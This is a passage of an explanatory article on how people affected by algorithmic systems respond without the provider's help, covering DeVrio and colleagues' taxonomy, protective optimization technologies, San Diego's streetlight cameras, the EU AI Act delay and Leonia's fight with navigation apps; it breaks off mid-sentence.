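# Responses from below to algorithmic harm: acting without the provider's cooperation

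## Algorithmic harm and who can act on it

Algorithmic systems are computer programs that score, sort, rank or recommend. Banks use them to decide who gets a loan, police forces to search for cars, and websites to choose which advertisement a visitor sees. When such a system harms people, most proposals for repair are directed at the organisation that runs it. A smaller body of research looks at how the people affected respond themselves, by changing or withholding the information they give the system, covering its cameras, gathering evidence, complaining or suing. Researchers call these actions responses from below, and they range from one person rewording a search to thirty organisations opposing a city's streetlights.

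### A loan decision, step by step

A bank's automated lending system has the parts that many of these systems share. The bank is the provider, meaning the organisation that builds, runs or controls the system. Several firms may divide that role, which makes it harder to know whom to approach. The bank has records of past loans, which include each borrower's income and debts and whether the borrower repaid. In training, a computer uses these records to adjust the numbers in a formula until the formula's predictions match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The finished formula is a model. A model that puts each case into one of a few categories, here "will repay" and "will default", is a classifier.

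Deployment begins when the bank starts using the classifier on new applicants. In this example, the formula then stays fixed until the bank retrains the classifier, that is, runs the training again with newer records. An applicant may get a different answer by entering different information, but this doesn't change the formula. People outside the bank can therefore try to influence the system in two ways. Deployment-time action changes the information people give to a system already in use, and needs no retraining. Training-time action changes the data from which a later version will learn, so it has no effect unless the bank trains on that data.

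Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 800 would repay and 200 would default. The bank approves 700 on the classifier's advice, and 660 of them repay while 40 default. Of the 300 it rejects, 160 would have defaulted and 140 would have repaid. If "will repay" counts as the positive answer, the 40 are false positives and the 140 are false negatives. These labels are a convention and would be swapped in a system built to detect defaulters.

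When the bank lends to someone who defaults (a false positive), it loses the unpaid balance and finds out about its mistake. When it rejects someone who would have repaid (a false negative), the applicant goes without the loan. The bank forgoes some interest but never learns of this mistake, because a person who received no loan leaves no repayment record for the next round of training. If the bank requires a higher score before lending, it will usually see fewer defaults but reject more people who would have repaid. A bank that tracks only defaults may well count that as an improvement.

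### Harm to users and to everyone else

In the literature on responses from below, algorithmic harm means more than a wrong prediction. *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power* (DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein, 2024) adopts a definition from earlier work by Renee Shelby and colleagues, in which algorithmic harm is the bad experiences people have because a system is operating in the world. By this definition, a flawed classifier that nobody has deployed harms no one, but a system can do harm even when it works exactly as its designers intended. For example, a camera that reads every number plate correctly may harm a driver by passing the record to an agency the driver fears.

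Shelby and colleagues divide algorithmic harms into five broad categories. Allocative harms are losses of a resource or an opportunity, as when a borrower is refused a loan. Representational harms include stereotyping. Quality-of-service harms arise when a system works worse for some groups than for others. The other two are harm to relations between people and harm to society at large.

The definition does not require the person to be a customer. The refused borrower had applied for a loan, but DeVrio and colleagues also include pedestrians in Arizona who had not signed up for anything when Waymo tested self-driving cars on their streets. Some of them, angry at the lack of consent and at injuries the cars had caused, slashed tyres and threw rocks. Whether or not these methods are justified, a non-user has few others, because she has no account to close, no settings to change and no purchases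 to withhold.

### "From below" and the San Diego streetlights

DeVrio and colleagues take the phrase "from below" from *HCI Tactics for Politics from Below*, a study of San Diego, California, by Whitney, Naval, Quepons and colleagues (2021). HCI is human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people and computers work together. The paper examined which HCI skills were useful to community organisations that demanded a say over surveillance technology after the city had left them out of the decision.

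Someone acts from below if they have no direct power over a system's design or deployment, however skilled or well connected they are. The San Diego campaign, for example, included software engineers and a university professor. DeVrio and colleagues extend the term to African governments and Indigenous nations that write their own data rules because foreign companies control so much of the infrastructure.

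San Diego agreed about a decade ago to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and other sensors. The city's Sustainability Department had proposed them to collect information on traffic and parking. Police realised only later that some 3,000 lights held cameras, and in 2018 they began using the footage to investigate crimes, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026). The article is a San Diego Union-Tribune history republished by PANA, an immigrant and refugee group active in the campaign.

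Two of the organisers tell the next part themselves. Irani and Alexander (2021), in *The Oversight Bloc*, recall that Khalid Alexander went to a public forum on the lights in the summer of 2019 and found nobody there but the presenters: a police captain, a city employee and an executive of General Electric, which made the lights. He called the Tech Workers Coalition, a group of workers in the technology industry, and activists from neighbourhoods that he expected police to watch most closely. They filled the room at the next forum. Within a month thirty groups had formed the TRUST SD Coalition. (Lilly Irani also co-wrote the 2021 study, so both accounts come from inside the campaign.)

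Much of the coalition's work was finding out what the system did. When a police officer told residents that the cameras did not record private property, an engineer pressed until the officer conceded that they did and that software then removed those parts of the picture. Another technology worker read the city's contract and found that General Electric owned the data. Students who tried to build demonstrations with the streetlight data found that it was not what the city had promised for planning. The coalition took this to a journalist, who published the story in April 2020, just before the city began cutting its budget because of Covid-19. The council refused to fund the lights. In September the mayor announced that the sensors would be turned off until the city had an ordinance to govern them, and in November the council unanimously approved one that required city departments to publish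 use policies and impact reports and to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

The victory was incomplete. The city lost access to the video, but Ubicquia, the Florida firm that had taken over the network, refused to stop recording. Irani and Alexander report that in one case, police took down a camera with its hard drive to get the footage.

The decision did not last either. In August 2023 the council approved cameras and number-plate readers on 500 streetlights, according to Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023). It also cut many of the ordinance's transparency provisions, according to the digital-rights organisation EFF. In December 2025, after hours of public comment, the council voted 5 to 3 to renew the policy for the plate readers, which Flock Safety supplied, according to Times of San Diego's *City Council backs SDPD surveillance policies despite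 opposition* (2025).

Eleven months later, on 16 November 2026, the council reversed itself and voted 7–0 to stop police use of the plate readers. Balc (2026) reported in *San Diego shuts off all ALPR, Smart Streetlight cameras* that it also rejected the policy for the streetlight cameras, by 5 votes to 2. One contract of nearly $12 million covered both systems, and the city could not separate them. The hardware was still on its poles the next day, according to KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026). Police have since said that Ubicquia will remove it.

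The coalition's work does not fully explain the result, since the same people had made much the same case in 2025 and lost. PANA's republished history also cites a growing national campaign against Flock and fear of the Trump administration's immigration crackdown. By then the coalition had seven years of practice, and the ordinance, though weakened, still gave the council a yearly chance to reconsider.

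### Nine types of response

San Diego is one of 96 cases that DeVrio and colleagues collected. They began with 10 cases from seven research papers they already knew, followed citations to and from those papers, and searched research literature, news and social media. A case qualified if the source described the system as algorithmic and if someone with no direct power over the system's design or deployment perceived harm from it and acted. The first searches, in spring 2022, found mostly cases from richer countries, so the researchers searched again with the names of neglected regions and added 50 responses from 26 cases. They stopped after a final round in 2023 added 19 responses but no new type.

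For each case, the researchers recorded the harm, the system, who suffered, and who acted and how. They also recorded the result people wanted and the result they got, where the source gave these. One case often included several responses. San Diego residents, for example, read documents, lobbied council members, held a press conference and formed a coalition. The researchers counted each response separately, for a total of 169, and grouped similar behaviour together without fixing the groups in advance. This produced nine types, including three forms of refusal and three forms of communication.

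| Type of response | Example | Aims |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigating an individual harm | Food-delivery workers in China ignore the app's route and take a shortcut they know | Protecting |
| Pursuing legal avenues | Business owners file almost 700 reports on the review site Yelp with the US Federal Trade Commission | Pressuring |
| Investigating further | A person in Rotterdam requests the information behind a welfare-fraud score | Strengthening |
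| Refusal: impairing the system | Chinese high-school students unplug face-recognition cameras in class | Protecting, pressuring |
| Refusal: depriving the system | Facebook users log out for a week | Protecting, pressuring |
| Refusal: confusing the system | Internet users install software that clicks advertisements at random or in bulk | Protecting, pressuring |
| Communication: complaining to those with more power | A worker in Alicante reports secret face recognition to Spain's data protection agency | Protecting, pressuring |
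| Communication: publicising the harm | Students and teachers demonstrate against algorithmic exam grades | Pressuring, strengthening |
| Communication: sharing and organising with others affected | Chinese delivery riders form chat groups and warn each other of difficult addresses | Protecting, strengthening |

The aims in the last column form the taxonomy's second layer and concern power. Protecting means using the power people already have to shield themselves or others. Community health workers in India did this when they distrusted an AI app's diagnosis and ran the test again, which gave the patient a second result without changing the app.

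Strengthening means building the capacity to protect or to press later. The Rotterdam request is an example. Knowing what went into a fraud score does not lower the score, but it gives the person information they can use to challenge it.

Pressuring means getting those in control to change something, whether by persuasion, bad publicity, lost revenue or law. AdNauseam, a browser extension that clicks every advertisement in the background, does a little pressuring and some protecting. The false clicks hide a user's real interests from the companies that track her and make those companies' data less accurate. Common Ground Workshop's *Taxonomy of Collective Action in Algorithmic Systems* (2026), which sorts responses by the goal a group pursues, lists the extension among collective interventions, and a simple calculation supports this. If an advertising network records a million genuine clicks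 a day and one user's browser adds 200 false ones, she obscures her own profile, but her false clicks are only 0.02% of the total, too few for any advertiser to notice. With 5,000 such users, half of all clicks are false. Protection can therefore start with one person, but pressuring the network takes many users and works only if the network fails to filter out the false clicks.

DeVrio and colleagues classified what people try but not how well it works, so the count of 169 gives no rate of success, and a type with many examples is not necessarily a successful one. The researchers looked only for documented responses, so they probably missed quiet workarounds, even ones that served a family for years, along with many failures. They also warn that cases from the Global North, broadly the richer countries, are still overrepresented despite the extra searches, which matters because a street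 protest that wins a reversal in one country may be dangerous in another.

### Reducing harm directly, or making someone else reduce it

Some responses reduce harm whatever the provider does, while others reduce it only by making the provider or a public authority act. This distinction matters more than the nine types for judging whether people can manage without the provider. The test is whether a response would still reduce harm if the provider heard of it and did nothing. The Indian patient would still have her second test, and a delivery driver who had put a sticker over the camera in his van would still be out of its view, but a petition would have changed nothing.

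The responses classed as protective are not neatly the same as those that reduce harm directly. DeVrio and colleagues count a complaint as partly protective because people make it to be safer, but it protects nobody until the recipient responds. Research and organising don't reduce harm immediately either. San Diego's coalition had technical skill but never touched a camera. It put pressure on the council and mayor, and for a time its success extended only as far as their authority, which ended at Ubicquia's servers.

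Direct mitigation is quicker than pressing for change, but it usually has to work within the existing system. Users of the hotel site Booking.com who thought its scores were too generous tried to correct them by altering the marks they gave, but the site's formula could not produce a score below 2.5. Pressure can remove such a limit, or the whole system. After worldwide protests over A-level grades, the school-leaving results on which British universities rely, the authorities replaced the algorithm's grades with teachers' grades. That remedy came after the harm, and DeVrio and colleagues note that students still ended up with different results from those they would have had if the algorithm had never existed.

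Training-time action falls between the two. Borrowers who want to change the bank's next classifier by adding to its records don't need the bank's cooperation or even its knowledge, but they do need it to keep collecting those records and training on them. If the bank buys its data elsewhere next year, their effort is wasted, even though the bank hasn't refused them anything.

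## The argument for acting without the provider

The theory behind many responses from below comes from computer scientists at EPFL in Lausanne, KU Leuven and TU Delft. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues, 2018), a short position paper, sets out the theory, and *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) develops it with a mathematical model and two case studies. The researchers propose protective optimization technologies (POTs), tools that let affected people counter a system's harm from outside, without the provider's cooperation. The name includes "optimization" because many such systems keep adjusting prices, rankings or routes to get more of something the provider wants.

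Both papers respond to research on algorithmic fairness, which gives providers ways to measure and reduce unequal treatment by their models. A bank might check whether its classifier wrongly rejects women more often than men and adjust it until the two rates match. The two papers accept that such work is useful but argue that it leaves a good deal of harm unaddressed. A fair algorithm can still do harm once it is in use, unequal treatment is only one kind of harm, and the provider may lack the knowledge, the means or the wish to act.

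### The machine and the world

The claim that a fair algorithm can do harm rests on a distinction in software engineering between a machine and its application domain. In *Software Requirements & Specifications*, Jackson (1995) writes that programmers build a machine by describing it, and that its application domain is the parts of the world that affect it or that it affects. An engineer has to look at the domain to find out what a system does, because the machine shows only how the system does it.

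Kulynych and colleagues borrow four more of Jackson's terms. The requirements describe what should be true in the world once the machine is running, and the domain assumptions describe what is assumed to be true there already. The specification describes what outputs the machine must produce from the inputs it senses, and the program carries this out. If the assumptions hold and the program meets its specification, the requirements should be met, but a false assumption can leave them unmet even when the program works as specified.

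Their example is an imaginary program that distributes police officers fairly among neighbourhoods. Suppose it sends equal patrols to two districts, and officers stop 1,000 people in each. If 1% of stops in one district and 3% in the other end in injury or wrongful arrest, 10 people are harmed in the first and 30 in the second. The program has still met its specification. The mistake was to assume that a police stop carries the same risk for everyone, and nobody could find that mistake by examining how the program allocates patrols.

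An algorithmic system also collects data on only part of what it affects. A home-rental site such as Airbnb records listings, bookings and reviews. It may treat every guest alike and still push up rents and change who can afford to live near its listings. A fairness test on the site's data would miss the harm to a tenant whose rent rises, because she isn't in that data.

### Harms other than bias

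Overdorf and colleagues list seven common side effects of optimisation. Fairness research usually studies one of them, unequal errors, as when a model scores well on average but gets minorities wrong. A system may also ignore people who don't use it, or serve its most profitable users best. It may experiment on people who bear the risk if the experiment fails, or stop working properly when a company moves it somewhere unlike the place its data came from. It may find a shortcut that meets its target without doing what anyone wanted. Finally, the search for better predictions encourages mass data collection, which concentrates power in a few companies.

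A fairness rule can spread a harm evenly without reducing it. For example, a rule could ensure that Uber drivers of every ethnic group are equally likely to find riders and earn similar wages, but if the company keeps those wages as low as it can, all the drivers are equally badly paid. Some fairness measures also add new harms. If a provider corrects a model by collecting more personal data about a minority, members of that minority lose some privacy.

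This part of the argument is hard to dispute, but it is modest. A fairness researcher need not believe that only equal treatment matters, and may think that employment law should deal with low pay. The argument is strongest against a company that presents a fairness test as proof that its system is harmless.

### Whether the provider can or will act

Providers know most about what is easy to record. Overdorf and colleagues note that Waze, Google's navigation app, has no explicit way to get feedback from non-users who live on the streets where it sends drivers. Better data would solve only part of the problem, because Waze could hardly afford to account for the peculiarities of every street, and it does not control the other navigation apps that send drivers down the same streets.

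A provider that tries to correct a harm may not succeed. Niantic, the company then behind the phone game Pokémon Go, relied on map data with gaps, so players in rural areas and majority-Black neighbourhoods found fewer creatures to catch. The company tried to correct this by processing its data differently, but struggled to do so.

Other providers may not want to try to reduce harm. Researchers in AI safety often describe harm as an accident, in which designers chose the wrong objective or lacked good data. Overdorf and colleagues object that the objective may be the one the company wants. They cite a lawsuit that accused Facebook of overstating how long people watched videos by as much as 900% to raise advertising revenue. They argue that even customers with money and lawyers, such as these advertisers, may be unable to rely on a provider's honesty. DeVrio and colleagues give an example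 closer to the people this literature is about. When families criticised Amazon for recommending products used for suicide, the company replied that customer safety was a top concern and continued to sell them.

These examples show that providers sometimes fail to act, though not how often. They also don't show that anyone else can do better. Kulynych and colleagues argue that affected people can, because they experience the harm directly, know their own interests better than a provider can model them, and don't depend on the provider's incentives. These reasons are plausible, but a person may know exactly how a system harms her without knowing which change to its inputs would help.

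Overdorf and colleagues say that providers should bear the cost of the harms they cause, through stricter design practices, regulation, taxation and democratic control. The researchers offer protective optimization technologies (POTs) for cases where this has not happened.

### Measuring what is lost

Kulynych and colleagues express the argument with three quantities. The provider's utility, U, is the value the provider gets from the system. The true social benefit, B, is the system's value to people, including those who don't use it, and to their surroundings. The provider cannot observe B directly and works with an estimate, B̂ ("B-hat").

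The argument begins with an unusually generous provider, one that wants to maximise both its profit (U) and its estimate of social benefit (B̂). It discards any option that another option beats on one count without losing on the other. From the remaining options, which are called Pareto-optimal, it picks the one with the highest estimated social benefit. Profit therefore does little more than break ties, which is true of few companies. The model is deliberately generous because, if even this provider does harm, good intentions aren't enough to prevent it.

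In an invented example, a home-rental site can promote whole flats (option X) or spare rooms in hosts' own homes (option Y). When the site estimates social benefit, it counts guests and hosts but not neighbours. Neighbours would lose 4 units under X, through noise and higher rents, and nothing under Y.

| Option | Provider's utility, U | Estimated benefit, B̂ | True benefit, B |
|---|---|---|---|
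| X: promote whole flats | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Y: promote spare rooms | 7 | 5 | 5 |

X looks better on both counts, so the well-meaning site picks it and sees no conflict between profit and the public good. With the true figures it would have seen one, and since it puts social benefit first, it would have picked Y. The externality is the true benefit of the option it chose minus the true benefit of the option it would have chosen with full knowledge:

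ΔB = B(X) − B(Y) = 2 − 5 = −3

The site's mistake has left society 3 units worse off. A site run only for profit would pick X whatever its estimate, even if the true benefit were −10. Kulynych and colleagues therefore expect larger externalities where a provider has no incentive to care.

For smooth functions with a single peak, and for very small errors, the researchers derive that the loss from a wrong estimate grows roughly with the square of the error. Suppose the site limits how many nights a month a host may let a flat, and the true benefit falls with the square of the distance from the best limit. The loss to society is 1 unit if the site is off by one night, 4 if it is off by two, and 9 if it is off by three. The researchers stress how fast the loss grows, but the same result means that a provider whose estimate is nearly right does very little damage.

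The definition of ΔB also misses some of the harms that the researchers care about, because it measures only the harm caused by misjudgement. It compares the provider's choice with the best option available, so it equals zero whenever the estimate is correct. Kulynych and colleagues point out elsewhere that a face-recognition system could treat every skin colour alike, and its provider could understand its effects perfectly, while everyone it watched lost privacy. If every available setting has this effect, ΔB is zero despite the harm.

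A larger difficulty is that nobody can observe B. Kulynych and colleagues call it a "god's view" and concede that a single function cannot capture every human need. Adding up benefits also hides who gets them. The 2 units under X combine a gain of 6 for guests and hosts with a loss of 4 for neighbours, who may reasonably object to a calculation in which other people's holidays make up for their higher rent. The researchers cite the economist Amartya Sen, who criticised measures of welfare that ignore its distribution, and admit that they struggled to express POTs in these terms. The model is useful for locating where a provider's reasoning can go wrong, but it can't be used to calculate how much harm a real system does.

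### Changing the inputs of a system that adapts

A POT's designer faces a problem with two levels, because the provider will respond to whatever the group does. The group chooses new inputs, and the provider then chooses the settings that serve it best given those inputs. In the notation of Kulynych and colleagues, x stands for the inputs as they would have been, x′ for the altered ones, C for the cost of altering them, and θ′ for the provider's new settings. The group looks for the x′ that

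- makes C(x → x′) as small as possible, and
- makes B_pot(θ′) as large as possible,
- where θ′ is the setting that maximises U given x′.

B_pot is the benefit the group pursues, which need not be the benefit of society as a whole. Since lowering the cost usually lowers the benefit too, a designer can fix one and optimise the other. Kulynych and colleagues do this for a town that wants to keep out through traffic at the least cost to itself.

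In the rental example, suppose the site cares only about its own utility and has chosen X. Residents of a building can lock their courtyard gate in the evening. A host who lives in the building will let guests in, but guests renting a whole flat wait outside and leave bad reviews. Each locked gate reduces the site's utility from X by 0.3 and doesn't affect Y. With three locked gates, X still gives the site 7.1, compared with 7 for Y, so it keeps X. With four, X gives it only 6.8, so it switches to Y.

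If each locked gate causes residents 0.5 units of inconvenience, four gates cause 2 units, and the neighbours recover the 4 units they had been losing. Three gates would have caused 1.5 units of inconvenience and achieved nothing, and a fifth would add inconvenience without any further benefit. The residents therefore need to know the threshold, which depends on the site's profits. Their experience of noise and rising rents doesn't help them work it out.

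The model also stops after one response. Once the residents unlock their gates, X is again worth 8 and the site has an incentive to return to it, so the residents may have to put up with locked gates indefinitely. Or the site may learn to ignore reviews that mention a gate. The model leaves out this possibility because its provider adjusts its settings to the new inputs without checking whether someone has altered them on purpose.

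Kulynych and colleagues divide the inputs that a group can change into what users enter, what third parties supply, and the market and legal conditions in which the provider operates. For Uber, these include drivers' use of the app, city planning and rules on pay. This range is too broad to be very useful, since it makes a minimum-wage law a kind of POT. Such a law changes a company's calculations from outside, but legislators pass it, and it binds the company whether or not the company's software responds.

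### Removing, mitigating, shifting and exposing harm

Kulynych and colleagues give POTs four possible aims, the best of which is to remove the harm. Pokémon Go players, for instance, edited OpenStreetMap, a free map that anyone can change, to make the game more likely to place resources in their area. If the game used the corrected map, the shortage there would disappear, and the company would have better data than it had produced itself.

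People who cannot remove a harm may still be able to reduce it. Customers of the grocery-delivery service Instacart tipped 22 cents in the app and the rest in cash at the door, so that the company's pricing system would not register the cash. The workers took home more, but the system that set their low pay was still in place.

A POT may also shift harm to where it does less damage or is easier to deal with. When doctors change the codes on insurance claims to get a patient's treatment reimbursed, they move the cost to the insurer, and possibly to its other customers. That may be a good exchange if the patient would otherwise go without treatment and the other customers each pay a few cents. But defending it requires counting the harm in both places, which the group that acts has little reason to do, and the people who receive the harm usually have no say in the decision.

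The aim of exposing harm is more doubtful. Kulynych and colleagues argue that when a provider acts to make a protective optimization technology (POT) less effective, it exposes its need to keep its power over people and its ability to manipulate their surroundings. Read literally, this means that a POT succeeds even if the provider blocks it, because blocking it exposes the provider, and that it could fail only if nobody noticed it.

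A provider's reaction is weak evidence of its motives. A rental site would remove misleading reviews whether it wanted to protect its profits or its guests, and outsiders would see the same thing either way. It might also filter the reviews quietly, and then the residents would lose their influence and the public would learn nothing.

Exposure deserves credit as a form of pressure when it tells people something they did not know and someone then acts on it. San Diego's campaigners exposed the streetlights in this way without needing a failed tool. Publicity can also do damage. DeVrio and colleagues warn that publicising Amazon's recommendations told more people about the method of suicide.

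### The case for repair by the provider

A provider has access that no outside group can match. The bank in the earlier example could lend to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject and see how many repaid. This would give it an estimate of its false negatives, which it can't get from its ordinary records. It could also test a correction before using it and withdraw it if it did harm. Outsiders usually have to guess how the model works, and they learn the effect of acting on that guess by trying it on real people.

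Providers can also help more people. When a bank corrects its classifier, the correction applies to every later applicant, including people who have never heard of the problem. A POT normally helps only those who know about it and have the means to use it, although one that changes the training data may help others too.

It also seems fair that the provider should pay to repair the system, because it chose to run the system and profits from it. DeVrio and colleagues hold that providers should ideally find and fix problems before anyone suffers, and that affected people should have no duty to do this for them.

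None of this contradicts the argument for POTs, which concerns what providers do rather than what they could do. A bank's access and reach do not help a rejected applicant if the bank does not use them. But a POT should still be compared with what the provider could achieve with those advantages. If a provider is willing to correct its system, a group that works around it instead has probably made a poor choice.

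### Law, and Europe's delay

The law can compel an unwilling provider to act. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, made Weight Watchers pay a fine and delete the data it had collected from children, along with the algorithms it had built with that data. An outside group could not have forced the company to delete those algorithms.

The most ambitious legislation of this kind is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which requires providers of "high-risk" systems to manage risks such as bias and inaccuracy and to have their systems assessed for conformity with the rules. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, legislators adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. According to the National Law Review, the stand-alone group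 includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, so it covers much of what people in this literature are trying to resist.

The official reason for the delay was that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. In a statement on the final vote, Marilena Raouna, Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs, said that legal certainty would also help innovation and growth (EEAS, *Artificial Intelligence*). The delay drew criticism from both sides. In January, the EU's data protection authorities had expressed concern and asked legislators to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that Brussels only gave itself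 more time.

The delay is longer for some people than the new dates suggest. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year in which the Act takes full effect. But the duties will not apply to a high-risk system already on the market when they begin unless its design later changes significantly. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit, it may keep selling others of the same type and model on the same terms. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but a private bank's unchanged credit-scoring system has no such deadline.

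The law has continued to develop. The same regulation banned AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent, a ban that has applied since 2 December 2026. It also allowed more organisations to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and under safeguards. This strengthens the case for repair by the provider, since a rejected applicant has no comparable access to other applicants' data. Existing data protection law still gives people rights over their own records.

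For someone looking for work or a loan in Europe, the AI Act's high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027, and they may not cover the system that assesses her application. This supports the claim that people sometimes have to act before the provider does. But a POT might not be ready any sooner, because somebody has to design the tool, find out how the system responds and persuade people to use it.

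### Objections and replies

Providers often describe people who adjust their inputs as gaming the system. Overdorf and colleagues reply that attempts to protect systems against gaming have reinforced inequality and mostly benefited the providers. Kulynych and colleagues add that their aim is social justice, and that POTs can serve the people least equipped to deal with the consequences of optimisation.

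Both replies assume that the people using these methods deserve to gain from them. But anyone can use them, including loan applicants who will not repay and companies that want to push a rival down a ranking. A better defence would judge each act separately. Paying a tip in cash deceives nobody about the work done, but a doctor who enters a false insurance code is lying to the insurer, even if out of sympathy for the patient.

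The effect on third parties also matters, because a POT can succeed by the measure its users have chosen and still leave people as a whole worse off. In the rental example, the locked gates raised the total benefit from 2 to 3, counting the residents' costs. If each gate had cost 0.9 instead of 0.5, the residents would still have had a net gain of 0.4, but the total would have fallen to 1.4.

DeVrio and colleagues found that the responses in their collection came largely from the communities that the systems had harmed, including people of colour and sexual and gender minorities. These people have to do the work of detecting the problem, finding a remedy and describing their experience in terms that officials and engineers will accept. Others may then take the credit. Turkopticon was meant to support workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, but its public reputation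 did more to raise the value placed on design than the value placed on the workers' labour.

Researchers can take over part of the work by building tools and helping people present their evidence, but they can't take over the risk. A driver who depends on a ride-hailing app may be unable to leave it, and a tenant who joins a campaign still has to give up evenings for it. The best reply is that waiting for the provider also harms these people. That justifies acting when nobody else will, but it doesn't justify a policy that relies on the people affected to act.

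**Relief for the provider.** If people repair the harm themselves, the provider may receive fewer complaints and have less reason to act. This has already happened in a mild form with social workers who used a tool to predict child maltreatment. To protect families, they adjusted for scores they thought biased or wrong. The provider got these corrections without paying for them, and they would make decisions made with the tool look better than its scores justified.

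Whether a response has this effect depends largely on whether it costs the provider money. The social workers' corrections cost the provider nothing. The locked gates protected the neighbours and also kept pressure on the rental site, which lost money for as long as it promoted whole flats. A group whose response costs the provider nothing can at least record what it has to correct and publish the results, so that the harm stays visible.

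Kulynych and colleagues themselves raise the objection that POTs could lead to arms races. If several groups deploy POTs against one system, those with the most knowledge and money are likely to build the most effective ones, and the groups that most need protection may end up with no influence. For example, a rich neighbourhood can hire a consultant to study a navigation app's routing, and the traffic may well then go through a poorer neighbourhood. The researchers answer that designers should build POTs that give weaker groups the means to respond, but they offer no method for doing this.

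Providers can join the race too, with better data and full control of the system, and they can use their terms of service against people who investigate it. Christian Sandvig and the American Civil Liberties Union brought a US case that gave researchers and journalists greater protection when they break a website's terms to test it for harm. DeVrio and colleagues want the same protection for the public, which would reduce the legal risk of taking part but not the providers' advantage in resources.

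Protective optimization technologies (POTs) work best when a system depends on a few inputs that people can change, but many companies combine purchases, location, browsing and records from other firms. Suppose an insurer scores customers by averaging ten equally weighted sources, each on a scale of 0 to 100, and a customer can change only her fitness tracker reading. If she raises that reading by 20 points, her score rises by 2. The insurer may also notice that the reading doesn't match the other nine sources and discard it.

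Kulynych and colleagues write that people who want to influence such a system would need to create "optimized doubles" of themselves, false versions that stay consistent across every channel. They have no technical answer to this, and they are greatly concerned that companies have built the infrastructure so that people have little chance to object. Where tracking is this broad, limits on what companies may collect would help people more than a better tool, and only a provider or a legislator can set them.

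## Towns and navigation apps

Navigation apps rely on estimates of how long each street takes to drive, and a town can change the actual driving times without the company's permission. This makes through traffic a promising case for protective optimization technologies (POTs). Waze uses information about traffic and road closures, much of it from its own users, to find each driver the fastest route. When a highway is slow, that route may run through a nearby town, whose residents put up with the traffic without benefiting from it. Kulynych and colleagues designed a method for such towns and tested it on maps of three of them, including Leonia, New Jersey, which had already tried to ban the traffic.

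### Leonia closes its streets

Leonia is a mile west of the George Washington Bridge into New York City. Drivers had used the town as a shortcut for decades, but its police chief, Tom Rowe, blamed apps like Waze for a new influx. The apps regularly sent thousands of cars a day through a town with 18 police officers, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018). In January 2018 Leonia closed most of its roads during rush hours to non-residents who had no business in town. Road crews put "Do Not Enter" signs on about 60 side streets, the Butler Eagle reported. The penalty was $200 or up to 15 days in jail.

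The closure led Waze and other apps to mark the streets as off limits to non-locals, according to CBS News. In effect, the ban was a deployment-time action. The borough's attorney later told News 12 New Jersey that the town had never enforced the ordinance. Any effect it had must therefore have come from the signs, the threat of a fine and the apps' maps.

WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Will Make Road Closure Warnings 'Less Foreboding'* (2018) reports that within a month of Leonia's ban on nonresident drivers, local businesses complained that they were losing customers, and the town agreed to put up clearer signs. Residents of neighbouring Englewood told CBS News that the ban had disrupted their commutes. Jacqueline Rosa, who lived in Edgewater and drove home through Leonia every day, sued the town on 30 January. That spring the state's attorney general said the closures were not legally valid,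 according to the Associated Press' *Judge tosses Leonia's ban on nonresident drivers*, and in June the state's Department of Transportation joined the case.

The department won on 30 August 2018, and the judge set out the reasons again that October in *Jacqueline Rosa v. Borough of Leonia* (Bariso, 2018). A New Jersey town needs the state transportation commissioner's approval for any traffic rule that affects a state road. Leonia had closed every street on the eastern side of Grand Avenue, which is a state road, without obtaining that approval. The court also ordered the town to tell the navigation apps that the streets were open, which removed the information that had kept the apps from sending drivers down them.

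Leonia asked the judge to reconsider the ruling or suspend it while the town corrected its mistake. Bariso refused, partly because he thought the many drivers who passed through each day would suffer more if the ban stayed than residents would if it was lifted. Residents, in his view, had only to leave for work or school a few minutes earlier. An affected group can be right about the harm it suffers and still lose when a court weighs that harm against the harm to others.

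The town had already passed replacement ordinances in September, covering about 55 streets for nine hours a day. The commissioner rejected them on their wording alone, relying on an attorney general's opinion from 1955. The Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey ruled in *In re Leonia Borough Ordinance Numbers 2018-15, 2018-14, and 2018-17* (2020) that she had to examine the town's evidence first. She did so and rejected the ordinances again.

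Leonia lost its last appeal on 29 April 2022. According to the decision by the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (2022), the town still relied on a 1998 traffic report and had not supplied the required certification from its engineer. The commissioner also found that the restrictions would create more traffic problems and hazards.

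She found that the department's own traffic counts indicated Leonia's rush-hour problems did not come from drivers leaving the highways and cutting through local streets to the bridge. The department was Leonia's opponent in the case, and the judges deferred to its expertise rather than assessing the counts themselves. But Leonia was already studying its traffic in 1998, years before Waze existed, so the app can't be to blame for all of it. It is still unclear how much of the traffic the apps caused.

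### Finding the cheapest streets to slow

Three days after the closure began, Kelcie Ralph, a planning scholar at Rutgers University, wondered why Leonia had not instead installed traffic diverters, narrowed some streets and made others one-way. She thought apps would be less likely to suggest a route through the town if it took long enough (*Leonia's ban on commuter traffic along local roads* (2018)).

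Kulynych and colleagues turned the same idea into a way to calculate which streets a town should slow. They represent the town as a graph, in which points are junctions and the lines joining them are street segments, each with a direction and a travel time. Cars leave the highway near one point, a, and rejoin it near another, b. The researchers don't know how Waze chooses routes, so they assume it sends cars through town whenever some route from a to b is quicker than the highway.

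The town can slow a segment with a lower speed limit, a stop sign, a traffic light or a speed bump. Each segment it slows gains a fixed amount of time and has a cost, which the researchers set equal to the segment's length because changes to a longer road are likely to affect the town more. The problem is then to

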